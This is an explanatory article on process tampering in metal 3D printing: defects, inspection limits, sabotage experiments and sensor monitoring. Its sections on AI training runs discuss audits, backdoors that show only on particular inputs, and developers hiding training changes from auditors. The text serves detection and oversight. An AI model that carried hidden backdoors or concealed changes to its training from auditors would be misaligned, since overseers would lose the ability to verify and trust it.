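# Process tampering in metal 3D printing and the detection of undisclosed changes to AI training runs

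## How metal parts and AI models are made and checked

Process tampering in metal 3D printing means changing the settings a machine uses to build a part without changing the part's design. The part comes out in the right shape, but the metal inside may be weaker than the buyer assumes. For this reason, Yampolskiy, Andel and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Security of Additive Layer Manufacturing*, thought process tampering could be the most dangerous kind of attack on the technology. Later experiments have produced weakened metal parts that still passed inspection.

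AI models present a comparable problem. A developer produces a model through a training run, a computation that uses data, code, settings and reward signals to set the model's weights (the numbers that determine its responses). The people who later test the model did not watch that computation. If the actual run differs from the one declared to them, it contains an undisclosed change, whether or not anyone intended it.

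An inspector can check a metal part or an AI model in two ways. Output inspection examines or tests the finished product without records of its production. Process inspection relies on those records or on measurements taken during production. Output inspection requires less of the manufacturer, so it matters how much an inspector can establish with it alone.

### From design file to metal part

Laser powder bed fusion is a form of metal 3D printing that builds a part by melting thin layers of powder with a laser. Software first cuts a computer-aided design model of the part into horizontal slices and plans the laser's path across each one. *Powder Spreading and Layer Deposition in Metal Powder Bed Fusion* (Astarita, 2026) describes the printing cycle. A blade or roller spreads a thin layer of metal powder over a platform, the laser melts the powder where the part should be solid, the platform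 drops by the thickness of one layer, and the blade or roller spreads fresh powder. Layers are typically 20 to 100 micrometres thick (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), so a part 20 mm tall with 40-micrometre layers needs 500 cycles. Afterwards, workers cut the part off its base plate, usually heat it to relieve internal stress, and machine the surfaces that must be smooth or exact.

A machinist starts with a block of metal whose strength the mill has already established, and cutting the block changes little except just below the surface. A metal printer makes the material and the shape in the same operation. Each spot of metal melts, freezes at a rate that can exceed 100,000 degrees per second, and heats up again as the laser passes beside and above it. Yang, Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Six-sigma Quality Management of Additive Manufacturing* that shape, internal structure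 and process conditions depend closely on one another in printing and only weakly in machining.

The stainless steel 17-4 PH, in its conventional wrought form, consists entirely of one crystal structure, martensite. According to *Unveiling Processing-Property Relationships in Laser Powder Bed Fusion* (Amiri, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2024), printed 17-4 PH often contains martensite mixed with ferrite and occasionally austenite, because some alloying elements evaporate more readily than others under the laser and each region heats and cools in its own sequence. This mixture affects the steel's strength and depends on the process parameters, which are print settings such as laser power, scan speed, line spacing and layer thickness. A buyer who holds a certificate for the powder therefore knows rather little about the finished metal.

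Even a buyer who had the full list of settings would not know everything that affected the part. Yang and colleagues say that over 50 input variables influence a part, and they describe disturbances that no operator chooses, such as soot that builds up on the optics during a long print. Astarita notes that the real thickness of the powder layer can differ substantially from the machine setting. In *Findings from the NIST/ASTM Workshop on Mechanical Behavior of Additive Manufacturing Components*, Hrabe, Barbosa and colleagues (2016) record one participant's report of large, unexplained differences in fatigue results between builds on the same machine.

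### Energy density

Engineers often combine the four best-known settings into a single figure, the volumetric energy density:

E = P / (v · h · t)

P is the laser power in watts, v the scan speed in millimetres per second, h the spacing between neighbouring scan lines in millimetres, and t the layer thickness in millimetres. The denominator is the volume of powder the laser covers each second. A watt is a joule per second, so E is in joules per cubic millimetre. In an ordinary print with P = 200 W, v = 800 mm/s, h = 0.1 mm and t = 0.04 mm, the laser covers 800 × 0.1 × 0.04 = 3.2 mm³ per second, and E is 200 / 3.2 = 62.5 J/mm³.

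An inspector can't recover any of these four numbers by measuring the part with a caliper. The design file sets the outline of each slice and the total height, so a 20 mm cube made with a weaker laser beam still measures 20 mm. The dimensions don't reveal the layer thickness either, since 500 layers of 0.04 mm and 400 layers of 0.05 mm both add up to 20 mm. Bad conditions can roughen a surface or distort a part, which an inspector might notice, but machining the part to size removes that evidence.

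The figure does help predict which of two internal defects to expect. With too little energy, the powder does not fully melt or bond, leaving an irregular gap called a lack-of-fusion defect. With too much, metal vaporises and the laser opens a deep, unstable cavity called a keyhole. When the keyhole collapses, it traps gas and leaves a roughly round pore in the solid metal. Hollow powder particles may also cause gas pores. According to Amiri and colleagues, engineers usually choose settings by printing small samples over a range of E, measuring the porosity of each, and keeping to the range where it is lowest.

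However, E is only a rough guide to quality. In *Is the energy density a reliable parameter for materials synthesis*, researchers varied laser power and speed together to keep E constant, and concluded that the formula only approximates the energy that goes into melting the powder. *Effects of the Energy Density on Pores, Hardness, Surface Roughness* reports on 27 specimens of 316L stainless steel. In those made at between 50 and 79 J/mm³, a range that includes the 62.5 from the example above, pores took up from 0.03% to 12% of a cross-section.

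A part's position on the build plate also affects its porosity, but the formula has no term for it. Yang and colleagues describe discs of a nickel alloy from a single print. One disc received about 80 J/mm³ under the machine maker's recommended settings and showed pronounced lack-of-fusion porosity. Another received twice as much energy and still had gaps, while a third, at 107 J/mm³, had practically none. The two porous discs had stood in the far corners of the build plate, where the machine's lens probably did not focus the laser properly.

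### Why fatigue life suffers first

Static strength is the load a part can bear in a single pull, and fatigue life is the number of load cycles it survives before it breaks. If scattered pores make up 1% of the volume, roughly 1% less metal carries a steady load, which barely reduces static strength. Fatigue life, however, can depend on a single badly shaped void, because a crack starts at the worst spot in the part and grows a little with each cycle.

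When a wide plate with an elliptical hole is pulled, the stress at the tips of the hole is 1 + 2a/b times the average stress, where a is half the hole's width across the direction of pull and b is half its height along that direction. This multiple is 3 for a round hole and 21 for a slit ten times as wide as it is high. Gas pores are close to round, whereas lack-of-fusion defects tend to be elongated and sharp-cornered.

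*Instrumented micro/macroindentation of porosity defects in laser powder bed fusion* (Weaver, Yin and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work in which porosity below 1% generally had little effect on tensile properties but could reduce ductility (how far the metal stretches before it breaks) and fatigue life. The paper also reports tests on 316L steel specimens that differed only in line spacing and heat treatment. After the same stress-relief treatment, specimens with about 4% lack-of-fusion porosity yielded at 467 megapascals when pulled along the build direction, compared with 468 for the standard print, but stretched only 37% before breaking, compared with 52%. When pulled across the build direction, the porous specimens had about 9% lower yield stress than the standard print, so the effect on yield stress also depends on the test piece's orientation.

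Razavi, Bordonaro and colleagues (2018), in *Fatigue Behavior of Porous Ti-6Al-4V Made by Laser-Engineered Net Shaping*, found a much larger gap in a titanium alloy. Their process deposits metal through a nozzle, so the numbers do not transfer directly to powder beds. Porous and non-porous specimens had almost the same static strength, but the stress range they could endure for a million cycles was 477 megapascals for non-porous specimens and 122 for porous ones. The porous specimens also had less than a third of the elongation, so an ordinary tensile test would have revealed a problem if the tester had checked elongation as well as strength.

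Wits, Scolaro and colleagues, in *The role of scan strategies in fatigue performance*, used laser powder bed fusion to print 78 aluminium alloy specimens with various deliberate defects. They machined all the specimens to the same 3 mm diameter, so measuring the diameter would not have distinguished them. Under the same peak load, the best group lasted almost 800,000 cycles on average. Groups with mostly round pores lasted between 100,000 and 140,000 cycles, and the group with lack-of-fusion defects lasted just over 60,000.

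### Inspecting a finished part

The most basic check is to measure the part's shape and dimensions. A coordinate measuring machine touches the part at many points with a probe, and the inspector compares the readings with the design. Related instruments measure surface roughness, but none of these measurements gives any information about the interior.

Weighing a part gives limited information about voids inside it. In the Archimedes method, the inspector weighs the part in air and again in water, calculates its density, and compares that with the density of the solid alloy. *Standard method for microCT-based additive manufacturing quality control 2* describes the method as very accurate, with some drawbacks: the inspector has to assume the density of the solid alloy, bubbles can cling to a rough surface, and a large cavity full of loose powder may go unnoticed. A small void also changes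 the average density too little to stand out. A round void half a millimetre across fills less than one ten-thousandth of a cubic centimetre of metal, and Wits and colleagues traced many failures to voids smaller than that.

The remaining checks on an intact part look for individual flaws and are all forms of non-destructive testing, which is inspection that leaves the part usable. Dye penetrant, a liquid that seeps into cracks, works only on flaws that reach the surface. Ultrasound can also detect internal voids, because they reflect part of a sound wave back to the sensor. Slotwinski, Garboczi and Hebenstreit (2014), in *Porosity Measurements and Analysis for Metal Additive Manufacturing Process Control*, made reference samples of known porosity to develop an ultrasonic sensor, reasoning that a change in porosity may indicate an unwanted change in the process. The uneven grain structure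 of printed metal scatters sound, which makes ultrasonic inspection harder. According to *Intelligent Non-Destructive Evaluation of Additively Manufactured Metal Parts* (2026), very small pores and lack-of-fusion defects generally fall below the detection limits of conventional ultrasound and radiography.

X-ray computed tomography (CT) is the most capable method. A computer combines hundreds or thousands of X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture made of small cubes, or voxels. Yang and colleagues give typical voxel sizes in the tens of micrometres or less, and a defect normally has to span two or three voxels to be detected. Commercial scanners typically miss voids under 10 micrometres. Wits and colleagues scanned thin aluminium rods and rejected everything smaller than about 50 micrometres as noise. Resolution gets worse as parts become larger or denser, so big nickel-alloy components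 are hard to inspect. CT also shows gaps far better than it shows the surrounding metal's crystal structure.

Only destructive tests measure strength and fatigue life directly. A laboratory can pull a piece until it breaks, load it repeatedly, or cut and polish it for the microscope. Amiri and colleagues polished 270 small printed cubes and pressed a diamond point into each one 36 times to map hardness. Because these tests destroy the part, manufacturers print witness specimens in the same build and test those instead. Specimens are weaker evidence about the part than they seem. The discs in the corners of the build plate show how much position can matter, and Yang and colleagues warn that settings optimised on simple test pieces may not suit another geometry.

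For some parts, no combination of these checks is enough. *Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction* (Park, Tilson and colleagues, 2024) addresses NASA components whose fracture would be critical and which inspectors cannot adequately screen after production. In such cases, aerospace and medical rules require evidence about the process as well as the part.

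### How a training run produces a model

A language model also acquires its properties during production. The developer chooses an architecture, which is the number of weights and the way they connect, and the weights start out as random numbers. The model's abilities come from the changes that training makes to those numbers. The architecture is roughly like the shape of a printed part, in that two models with the same architecture and number format take up the same storage space, whatever data they were trained on.

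Pretraining comes first. The model receives a very large body of text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training code then calculates a loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 1 the loss is zero, if p was 0.5 it is about 0.69, and if p was 0.01 it is about 4.6. In the simplest version, the code then adjusts every weight w by a small step:

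w_new = w_old − η · g

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the loss over a batch of text would change if that weight increased slightly, and η is the learning rate, which controls the step size. A large run repeats this update many times. The final weights are the starting values plus the sum of all the steps, and nobody can recover the individual steps from the sum.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. Developers usually begin by training it on examples of good answers, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores each one, and the training code makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a program that checks whether generated code passes its tests, or from a second model that predicts human preferences. The reward signal can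 strongly influence the model's behaviour, but a customer who downloads the weights does not receive it.

Throughout training, the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Developers need them to restart after a hardware failure and to measure progress. Checkpoints, along with lists of the data, versions of the code, settings, and logs of loss and reward, are the closest equivalent to a printer's build file and sensor log. An undisclosed change can involve any of these, such as a data source missing from the declared list, an error in the reward code, or an unreported round of post-training.

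### What an auditor can examine

In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The auditor can test only a small fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible inputs of just ten tokens, and real inputs are far longer. A backdoor is behaviour built into a model that appears only on particular inputs, so the auditor will miss it unless a test happens to trigger it. Often the auditor cannot test the model on its own, because the developer's service adds hidden instructions or filters the answers.

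An auditor with access to the weights can do a white-box audit. The auditor can record the model's internal activity while it processes an input, interfere with that activity, or train the model further and watch how it changes. A black-box audit allows much less, but a white-box audit is still output inspection, because the weights are the finished product and the auditor has to infer from them what happened during the training run.

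Training records make process inspection possible. With the data, code, settings and checkpoints, an auditor can attempt a replay, i.e., re-run part of the declared training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. But whoever kept the records and handed them over may have left something out or described a run that never happened.

### Who changed the run and who is checking

The usefulness of each kind of access depends on who made the change and who is looking for it. There are three distinct situations.

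An outsider may tamper with a developer's training run, for instance by corrupting data that the developer collects or by breaking into the training systems. The developer wants to find the change and has the weights, records and staff to look for it. The main worry is that an intruder who could alter the run might also be able to alter the records. A printing company is in much the same position when it inspects its own parts after an intruder has had access to its build files.

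An employee or a plain error may also introduce the change without the developer as an organisation knowing. The employee may have had every permission needed, in which case the change resembles ordinary work in the logs. Nobody is hiding an error, so comparing the declared settings with the recorded ones will often reveal it, provided that someone makes the comparison and the logs cover the fault. A list of settings would not include soot on a printer's optics, for example.

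Finally, a developer may conceal a change from an outside auditor. The developer being audited holds the records, decides what access to grant, and can prepare for the tests it expects. It may also have legitimate commercial reasons for refusing to share data or code. Buyers of printed parts face the same difficulty. Yampolskiy and colleagues noted that companies specialising in printing regard their combinations of parameters as intellectual property, and that their customers rarely see information about the process.

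## Printed metal parts that were weakened and still passed inspection

The main evidence that someone can weaken a printed metal part without an inspector noticing comes from two experiments published in 2021. In both, researchers interfered with laser powder bed fusion and found that the metal performed worse and that non-destructive testing could miss the damage or had difficulty detecting it. The idea is older, but the first tests used plastic, which is cheap to print and easy to break.

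### Experiments on plastic

*Cyber-Physical Vunerabilities in Additive Manufacturing Systems* (Sturm, Williams and colleagues, 2014) compared several ways to alter a part's digital model. Enlarging the part or moving its surfaces changes its dimensions, so a measurement can reveal the alteration. A void sealed inside the part leaves the outside unchanged. Weighing the part may not reveal the void either, because many printers fill enclosed spaces with a support material that is weaker than the plastic but about as dense. The team chose voids for its experiment partly because a machinist who cuts a part from a solid block can't produce them. In the tests, an internal void lowered the yield load of a tensile bar (the load at which it starts to deform permanently) by 14%, and the operators did not notice anything wrong.

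Another group later sabotaged the printed propeller of a quadcopter drone. The propeller broke in flight and the drone fell. This demonstrated every step from computer intrusion to physical failure, but one propeller is not enough to estimate how often an inspector would catch such a defect.

Rais, Ahsan and Ahmed (2025), in *Sabotaging Material Extrusion-Based 3D Printed Parts through Low-Magnitude Kinetic Manipulation Attacks*, made small changes to a plastic printer's movements. This changed the strength of their test bars by up to 25%, with no evident change in dimensions or mass. They contrast printed objects with digital files, which are easy to check for tampering because each has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. Printed objects have no equivalent. Every printer places material slightly off target, so an inspector has to accept a range of results,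 and a small deliberate change can stay within it.

Yampolskiy (2024), in *Additive Manufacturing Security*, warns that results on plastic may not carry over to metal, and notes that most security research has used desktop plastic printers, whereas industry needs results on metals and industrial machines. In the extrusion process that Rais and colleagues studied, a nozzle lays down threads of soft plastic, and the strength of the part depends on how well neighbouring threads stick together and which way they run. In a powder bed, a laser melts the new layer and remelts some of the solid metal underneath, which can repair a small fault there. Manufacturers also put some metal parts through hot isostatic pressing, in which hot gas at high pressure squeezes internal pores shut. A fault that would weaken a plastic bar might therefore disappear from a metal one. But plastic tests can also understate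 the danger, since many measure only static strength and not fatigue life.

### A few altered layers

Carrion, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of a Cyber-Physical Attack Effectiveness in Metal Additive Manufacturing*, tested the effect of powder layers too thick for the laser to fuse properly. They imitated this fault in a few selected layers and printed the rest of the part normally. The finished part had the right shape and looked normal, but it contained fusion defects and performed worse.

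The researchers ran the experiment on two different laser powder bed fusion systems and with two alloys, so the effect is not specific to one machine or one metal. Non-destructive testing could miss the damage. The tampering did not require changing the printer's firmware (its built-in control software), so a manufacturer could not rule it out by confirming that the firmware was genuine.

Carrion and colleagues showed that such a defect can escape detection, but they did not show that it usually does. An inspector's chance of finding one depends on the size of the defect, the shape of the part and the inspection method. Even so, the possibility of a missed defect means that a buyer cannot be sure a part is sound because it passed inspection.

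### Interference with the powder supply

Graves also led the second experiment, on the system that delivers powder to the build area. *Sabotaging metal additive manufacturing* (2021) considers several ways of interfering with this system and tests one. The researchers printed specimens of two stainless steels, 17-4 PH and 316L, and loaded them repeatedly until they broke. The manipulation reduced fatigue life by an amount that depended on the steel. Non-destructive tests on the specimens showed that the attack was difficult to detect.

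This test was more demanding than the pull tests on plastic bars because it measured fatigue life. It also involved the machine's powder supply, which is easy to overlook. A record of the laser's power and path could look normal even when the powder bed was badly supplied.

The authors conclude that such attacks could work against the complex parts used in military and civilian systems and remain undetected. This goes beyond what the fatigue tests showed, because they used simple specimens. A component carries loads unevenly, so a defect in a lightly loaded region may do no harm. But complex parts are harder to inspect than test pieces, so the authors' concern about detection seems reasonable. The two 2021 experiments also had several researchers in common, so confirmation by an unconnected laboratory would strengthen the evidence considerably.

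Other researchers have put artificial defects into printed metal for different reasons. In *Investigation of the Effect of Artificial Internal Defects on the Tensile Behavior*, Kim, Moylan and colleagues at NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, pulled samples of printed 17-4 steel inside a CT scanner to see how the defects behaved under load. *A Novel Framework for Identification of Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing* mainly proposes a way to protect print files, but it also reports tensile tests on parts printed with voids by laser powder bed fusion. Because both studies relied on tensile tests, the fatigue results on 17-4 PH and 316L still matter more for parts under repeated load.

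### Why two steels can respond differently

The same interference could affect two steels differently because it leaves different gaps in them. The two steels absorb heat differently and flow differently when molten, so one may fill a gap that stays open in the other.

The steels may also differ in how well they tolerate the same gap. Engineers often estimate this with the El-Haddad model, which Berez, Sheridan and Saldaña, in *Extreme variation in fatigue*, adapted to predict the life of printed 17-4 steel. In its basic form, the model gives the range of stress that metal with a defect can survive indefinitely:

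S = S₀ · √(a₀ / (a + a₀))

S₀ is the range that defect-free metal can survive, a is the size of the defect, and a₀ is a length that depends on the material:

a₀ = (1/π) · (K / (Y · S₀))²

K is the threshold below which a crack does not grow, and Y is a correction for the defect's shape and position. A defect much smaller than a₀ hardly reduces the metal's fatigue strength. With a defect of size a₀, the metal keeps 1/√2 of that strength, or about 71%.

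If two steels have the same K but one has twice the defect-free fatigue strength S₀, the stronger steel's a₀ is a quarter of the weaker steel's. A defect that lowers the weaker steel's fatigue strength by 29% is then four times the stronger steel's a₀, and it leaves the stronger steel with only √(1/5), or 45%, of its fatigue strength. The stronger steel can still bear more stress than the weaker one, but it has lost a much larger share of the strength its designer was counting on.

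Hardened 17-4 PH is a strong steel and 316L is a soft, ductile one. Berez and colleagues' 17-4 PH specimens yielded at 1,146 megapascals on average, more than twice the figure for the printed 316L in the previous section. A given gap should therefore reduce the fatigue strength of 17-4 PH by a larger percentage. This expectation comes from theory, and the fatigue tests did not confirm it as the explanation, since real steels also differ in K.

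### Thick parts and CT scans

CT resolution gets worse in larger parts partly because, in an ordinary scan, the whole width of the part has to fit on the flat detector that records X-ray views as the part turns. With a detector 2,000 pixels across, voxels can be as small as about 10 micrometres for a part 20 mm wide, but only about 100 micrometres for one 200 mm wide. If a void has to span two or three voxels to be visible, the smallest visible void in the larger part would be 200 to 300 micrometres across.

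Metal also absorbs X-rays. The number of photons that pass through a thickness x is

N = N₀ · e^(−μx)

where N₀ is the number that enter and μ measures how strongly the metal absorbs them. For steel and X-rays of 100 kiloelectronvolts, μ is about 0.29 per millimetre. Roughly 31% of the photons get through 4 mm of steel, but only 0.3% get through 20 mm.

A void 50 micrometres across lets about 1.5% more X-ray photons through along its line, however thick the surrounding metal is. The scanner has to distinguish this increase from random variation in the photon count, which is about 1/√N of a count of N. If 100,000 photons enter 4 mm of steel, about 31,000 come out and the random variation is about 0.6%, so the void is visible. In 20 mm of steel, only about 300 come out, the variation is close to 6%, and the void can't be seen in a single image. Combining many images partly makes up for this.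 More energetic X-rays can also help because they penetrate further, but they reduce the contrast between metal and void.

Berez and colleagues faced this limit in their own study. Their fatigue specimens were 6 mm thick at the narrowest point. To get voxels of 11 micrometres, they machined the ends of some specimens down to 4 mm and scanned those, which an inspector can't do with a finished turbine part. Even at that resolution, they counted only pores of at least 22 voxels, equivalent to a sphere about 38 micrometres across, because smaller marks did not reliably match pores that a person could see in the images.

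CT can still reveal large gaps in thick parts and quite small ones in thin walls, and an inspector who suspects a particular region can sometimes scan it more closely. But a clean scan rules out only defects above a certain size, and that size depends on the part.

### How much sound parts differ

An inspector who finds some pores, or sees a few witness specimens break early, still has to decide whether the result is abnormal. This is difficult when ordinary prints vary as much as those of Berez and colleagues did.

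The researchers made four identical builds of 17-4 steel on a commercial machine, using the manufacturer's recommended settings and new powder from a single lot. They gave all the specimens the same heat treatment, then machined and polished them until none had a visible surface flaw. They tested 45 of the specimens under the same repeated load, which peaked at 76% of the steel's yield stress.

The first specimen to fail lasted 21,546 cycles, or about 45 minutes at eight cycles per second. The longest-lived of those that broke, which came from the same build, lasted 1,766,801 cycles, or about two and a half days. Another specimen was still intact when the researchers stopped its test at 3.9 million cycles. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 194%, whereas fatigue tests typically give 25% to 75%.

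Nobody had tampered with the four builds, and they did not differ systematically from one another. Within a build, however, specimens from some positions tended to last longer than those from others, and the scatter also varied with position. Differences in the concentration of defects explained much of this variation. Earlier work suggests that these differences may come from droplets of metal that the laser throws onto the powder, or from clouds of vaporised metal that weaken the beam.

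A short calculation shows how far such scatter can hide a deliberate change. Assume that fatigue lives follow a lognormal distribution, as engineers often do, and that an inspector compares n specimens from a suspect source with n from a trusted one. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real change, the inspector needs roughly

n = 15.7 · σ² / (ln r)²

Here r is the factor by which fatigue life has fallen, and σ² is the variance of the logarithm of life. A coefficient of variation of 194% gives σ² ≈ 1.56. To detect a halving of fatigue life, the inspector would need to break about 51 specimens from each source, but each build in the study held only 12 fatigue specimens. With a coefficient of variation of 50%, eight from each source would be enough. Even in the more scattered data, about five from each source would reveal a tenfold loss of life. Natural variation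 therefore hides moderate damage much better than severe damage. The inspector could also improve detection by comparing specimens from matching positions on the build plate, since position accounts for some of the scatter.

All of this assumes that the change affected the witness specimens too. If it affected only the part, breaking any number of specimens would not reveal it.

Powder is another ordinary source of variation. In *Effect of Powder Characteristics on Fatigue Performance*, Poudel, Soltani-Tehrani and colleagues compared two batches of 17-4 PH powder. They explain that how a powder flows and spreads, and the pores inside its grains, can affect the porosity of the part and hence its fatigue performance. A drop in fatigue life after a new powder delivery may therefore have an innocent cause, even though it resembles the effect of sabotage on the powder supply.

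### Reasons to doubt the danger

Some tampering would be easy to catch. Carrion and colleagues say that a wrong setting is easily detectable when it affects an entire build, as an accidental one normally would. The witness specimens would then have the same fault as the parts, and a laboratory would find a serious fault when it broke them. Detection is less certain when the change is small or affects only part of the build.

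Designers also leave a margin. A safety factor is the ratio between the load a part should be able to bear and the load its designer expects, and Yampolskiy notes that damage within this margin causes no harm. A change to the print might even improve the part. If the designer requires a part to last four times its planned service life, a change that halves its fatigue life still leaves it with twice the life it needs. But in the aluminium specimens that Wits and colleagues tested, lack-of-fusion defects cut average life to about a thirteenth of the best group's. The margin also covers ordinary variation, and a poor position in the printer may use up most of it before anyone tampers with the process.

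*State of Security Awareness in the AM Industry* (Yampolskiy, Bates and colleagues, 2022) noted that, as of mid-2020, there had been no widely publicised report of a real attack specific to 3D printing. It also described a 2020 survey of 69 people from 64 organisations, recruited through industry mailing lists. Of the 56 who answered a question about their biggest security concerns, 50 chose theft of technical data and 23 chose sabotage. One respondent thought accidental data corruption was probably a greater risk than hacking.

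Five survey respondents also said their organisation had experienced a cyber incident related to 3D printing, while 50 said theirs had not, according to results Yampolskiy later presented. Nobody used the space provided to outline what had happened. The five incidents could have been ransomware or stolen designs, so they are not evidence of sabotaged parts. The 50 negative answers do not establish much either, because the respondents were volunteers, mostly from US organisations, and Yampolskiy and colleagues caution that one employee may not know everything the organisation does.

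No confirmed case seems to have emerged in the next few years. In a talk in April 2024, Yampolskiy still described an attack on the industry as a matter of "when", and cited the five unexplained incidents from 2020 as examples of real-world experience. The opportunity for tampering does appear to exist, since a 2021 audit by the US Department of Defense's Inspector General found that the sites it reviewed did not consistently protect the department's 3D printing systems against unauthorised changes.

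Sabotage leaves no distinctive trace in the metal, which makes the lack of known cases less reassuring. When a printed part breaks from fatigue, an investigator examines the fracture surface under a microscope for the defect where the crack began. If the defect is a lack-of-fusion gap, the cause may be a deliberate change, a poor batch of powder or an unlucky position on the build plate. The investigator often can't tell which from the broken part alone and will need records of how the machine built it.

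## Monitoring the print instead of the part

Sensors can make such records during printing. In laser powder bed fusion, each layer is briefly exposed before the next one covers it, so a sensor can measure metal that will later sit deep inside the part, where small voids are hard to resolve with X-rays. Zalameda, Hocker and colleagues (2025), in *In-situ Inspection of Laser Powder Bed Fusion Ti-6AL-4V Additive Manufacturing*, add that an operator may be able to correct a defect during the print, or stop the print if the defect is serious.

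### Comparing a print with a trusted one

A sensor reading is of little use without a reference to compare it with. Manufacturers usually create one by printing several copies of a part and recording the sensor's signal during each print. A laboratory then breaks or cuts up copies to confirm that they have the right shape and strength. If they pass, their recordings become the reference, and the manufacturer compares the recording of every later print with them.

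If the recordings show the same signal for a part that the laboratory destroyed and a part that the customer receives, and the signal captures everything that affects strength, the destroyed part's test results also apply to the customer's part. In practice, each signal captures only some of what affects strength.

The reference also applies to only one design on one printer. A company that makes thousands of identical brackets can spare ten of them, but a company that makes a single custom implant would have to print and destroy several extra copies.

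### Motor current on a plastic printer

Moore, Gatlin and colleagues (2017), in *Power Consumption-based Detection of Sabotage Attacks in Additive Manufacturing*, tried this approach on a desktop plastic printer. They measured the current to each of its four motors with a probe clipped around the wires. An intruder might falsify anything on the printer's computers, but a motor turns only when current flows through it, so the current is good evidence of how the motor moved.

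The researchers printed a small ten-layer cube at least 10 times for each motor, or 40 times in all, to establish the normal signal and how much it varied. They then altered individual commands in the print file and recorded each altered version at least three times per motor. The system raised an alarm if a new recording differed from the reference clearly more than normal prints differed from one another.

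The current in the X and Y motors, which control horizontal movement, revealed every change to that movement. Normal recordings differed by less than 0.5 amps, but a single extra command raised the difference to nearly 2 amps because it slightly delayed everything after it, so the recordings no longer lined up.

No normal print set off an alarm, but the experiment was too small to show that false alarms are rare. Even if ten out of ten normal prints pass, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, because a system that wrongly rejects 26% of normal prints still has a 5% chance of passing ten in a row.

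The other two motors gave weaker signals. The Z motor, which changes the height, runs only briefly between layers, and the current to the motor that feeds the plastic varied a lot even in normal prints. A person could see the effects of the alterations in plots of these signals, but the effects did not trigger the automatic alarm. As a result, the system entirely missed one kind of alteration, in which the nozzle followed its normal path but briefly stopped depositing plastic.

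A weakened laser would cause a similar problem. Small moving mirrors steer the beam in a powder bed machine, and they can follow the same path whether the laser is at full power or switched off. Motor current could reveal a change in the path, but not in the energy that reaches the powder. Moore and colleagues accept that a powder bed machine would probably need further instruments to monitor the heat source, such as an infrared camera.

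Other simple signals have similar gaps. Brandman (2017), in *A Physical Hash for Preventing and Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing*, timed each layer on a plastic printer and could detect a 1 mm void in a layer 30 mm square. The thesis also found that nozzle temperature affects the plastic's strength, but layer times would not reveal a temperature change. *Detecting Part Anomalies Induced by Cyber Attacks on a Powder Bed Fusion* (2022) describes a monitor for a laser sintering machine that tracks print bed movement, chamber temperature and how long the laser fires. The monitor checks a part in under three seconds, but firing time does not measure laser power.

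### Light from the melt pool

The laser creates a small pool of molten metal that gives off light, and the amount of light depends on the energy the pool receives. Photodiodes, which convert light into an electrical signal, can measure this light many thousands of times a second.

Doyle, Egan and colleagues (2021), in *Application of the STRAY statistical learning algorithm*, used photodiodes to monitor small lattices printed in Ti-6Al-4V, a titanium alloy common in implants and aircraft. One photodiode measured the laser beam. Two others measured light from the melt pool, one detecting the glow of plasma and the other infrared. The researchers lowered the laser power by a third or two thirds, or switched the laser off, for one to nine layers. They made four copies of each type of lattice, one near each corner of the build plate. Three types failed to print because the laser was off for too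 many layers, which left twelve types.

The light from the melt pool closely followed the drop in power. When the laser was off for three layers, the plasma signal differed from that of a normal print by about 91%, and the infrared signal by about 78%.

It was harder to pick out the altered layers automatically. The team used an algorithm that flags readings unusually far from the rest, and scored it with the F1 measure:

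F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged layers that were altered, and R is the share of altered layers that the algorithm flagged. If nine layers were altered and the algorithm flags those nine plus three normal ones, P is 0.75, R is 1 and F1 is about 0.86. Because the signals were noisy, the researchers also tried four standard ways of smoothing them. The table gives the average F1 for each signal and the number, out of twelve, of specimen types in which the algorithm flagged nothing.

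| Smoothing | Laser: F1 | Plasma: F1 | Plasma: nothing flagged | Infrared: F1 | Infrared: nothing flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | – | 12 | – | 12 |
| Savitzky-Golay | 0.38 | 0.68 | 4 | 0.74 | 4 |
| Butterworth | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Moving average | 0.45 | 0.84 | 3 | 0.84 | 5 |
| Gaussian | 0.82 | 1.00 | 11 | – | 12 |

The raw laser signal alone was almost enough to identify the altered layers. The melt-pool results are weaker than they look, because the averages evidently leave out the types in which the algorithm flagged nothing. The perfect score for Gaussian smoothing comes from only one of the twelve types. If a complete miss counts as zero, the moving average's 0.84 falls to 0.63 for plasma and 0.49 for infrared. Doyle and colleagues also reduced noise by averaging the readings from the four copies of each type before running the algorithm, whereas a manufacturer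 usually has to judge one part at a time.

Banerjee, Rounak and colleagues later analysed the same data corner by corner in *Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025). They used a spiking neural network, which can run on chips that use very little energy. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.87 for the plasma signal and from 0.50 to 0.81 for infrared, and the smallest reduction in power was the hardest to detect. However, the researchers adjusted the amount of smoothing to the size of the reduction, which an inspector could not do without already knowing what had changed.

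Smoothing matters so much because the signal also varies between normal layers. *Using in-situ process monitoring data to identify defective layers* (Egan, Ryan and colleagues, 2021), a companion study on the same kind of lattice, describes a statistical test of the laser signal that flagged 88 layers in a specimen with only one altered layer. Most of them were where the struts of the lattice meet. Heavy smoothing reduced the number to 15. The researchers therefore repeated the test with many levels of smoothing and kept only the layers it flagged every time. This identified exactly the altered layers and flagged none in the normal prints.

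An accident then provided a more realistic test. Damage to the wiper that spreads the powder left a void about 2 mm across in a lattice meant to be normal. The laser had worked properly, and Egan and colleagues found nothing unusual in its signal. But the plasma signal's deviation from normal jumped to about 27% at the layer where the damage occurred, and the test flagged 30 layers, all in the region of the void. A record of the laser alone would have missed this defect, and it might also miss the interference with the powder supply in the 2021 experiment.

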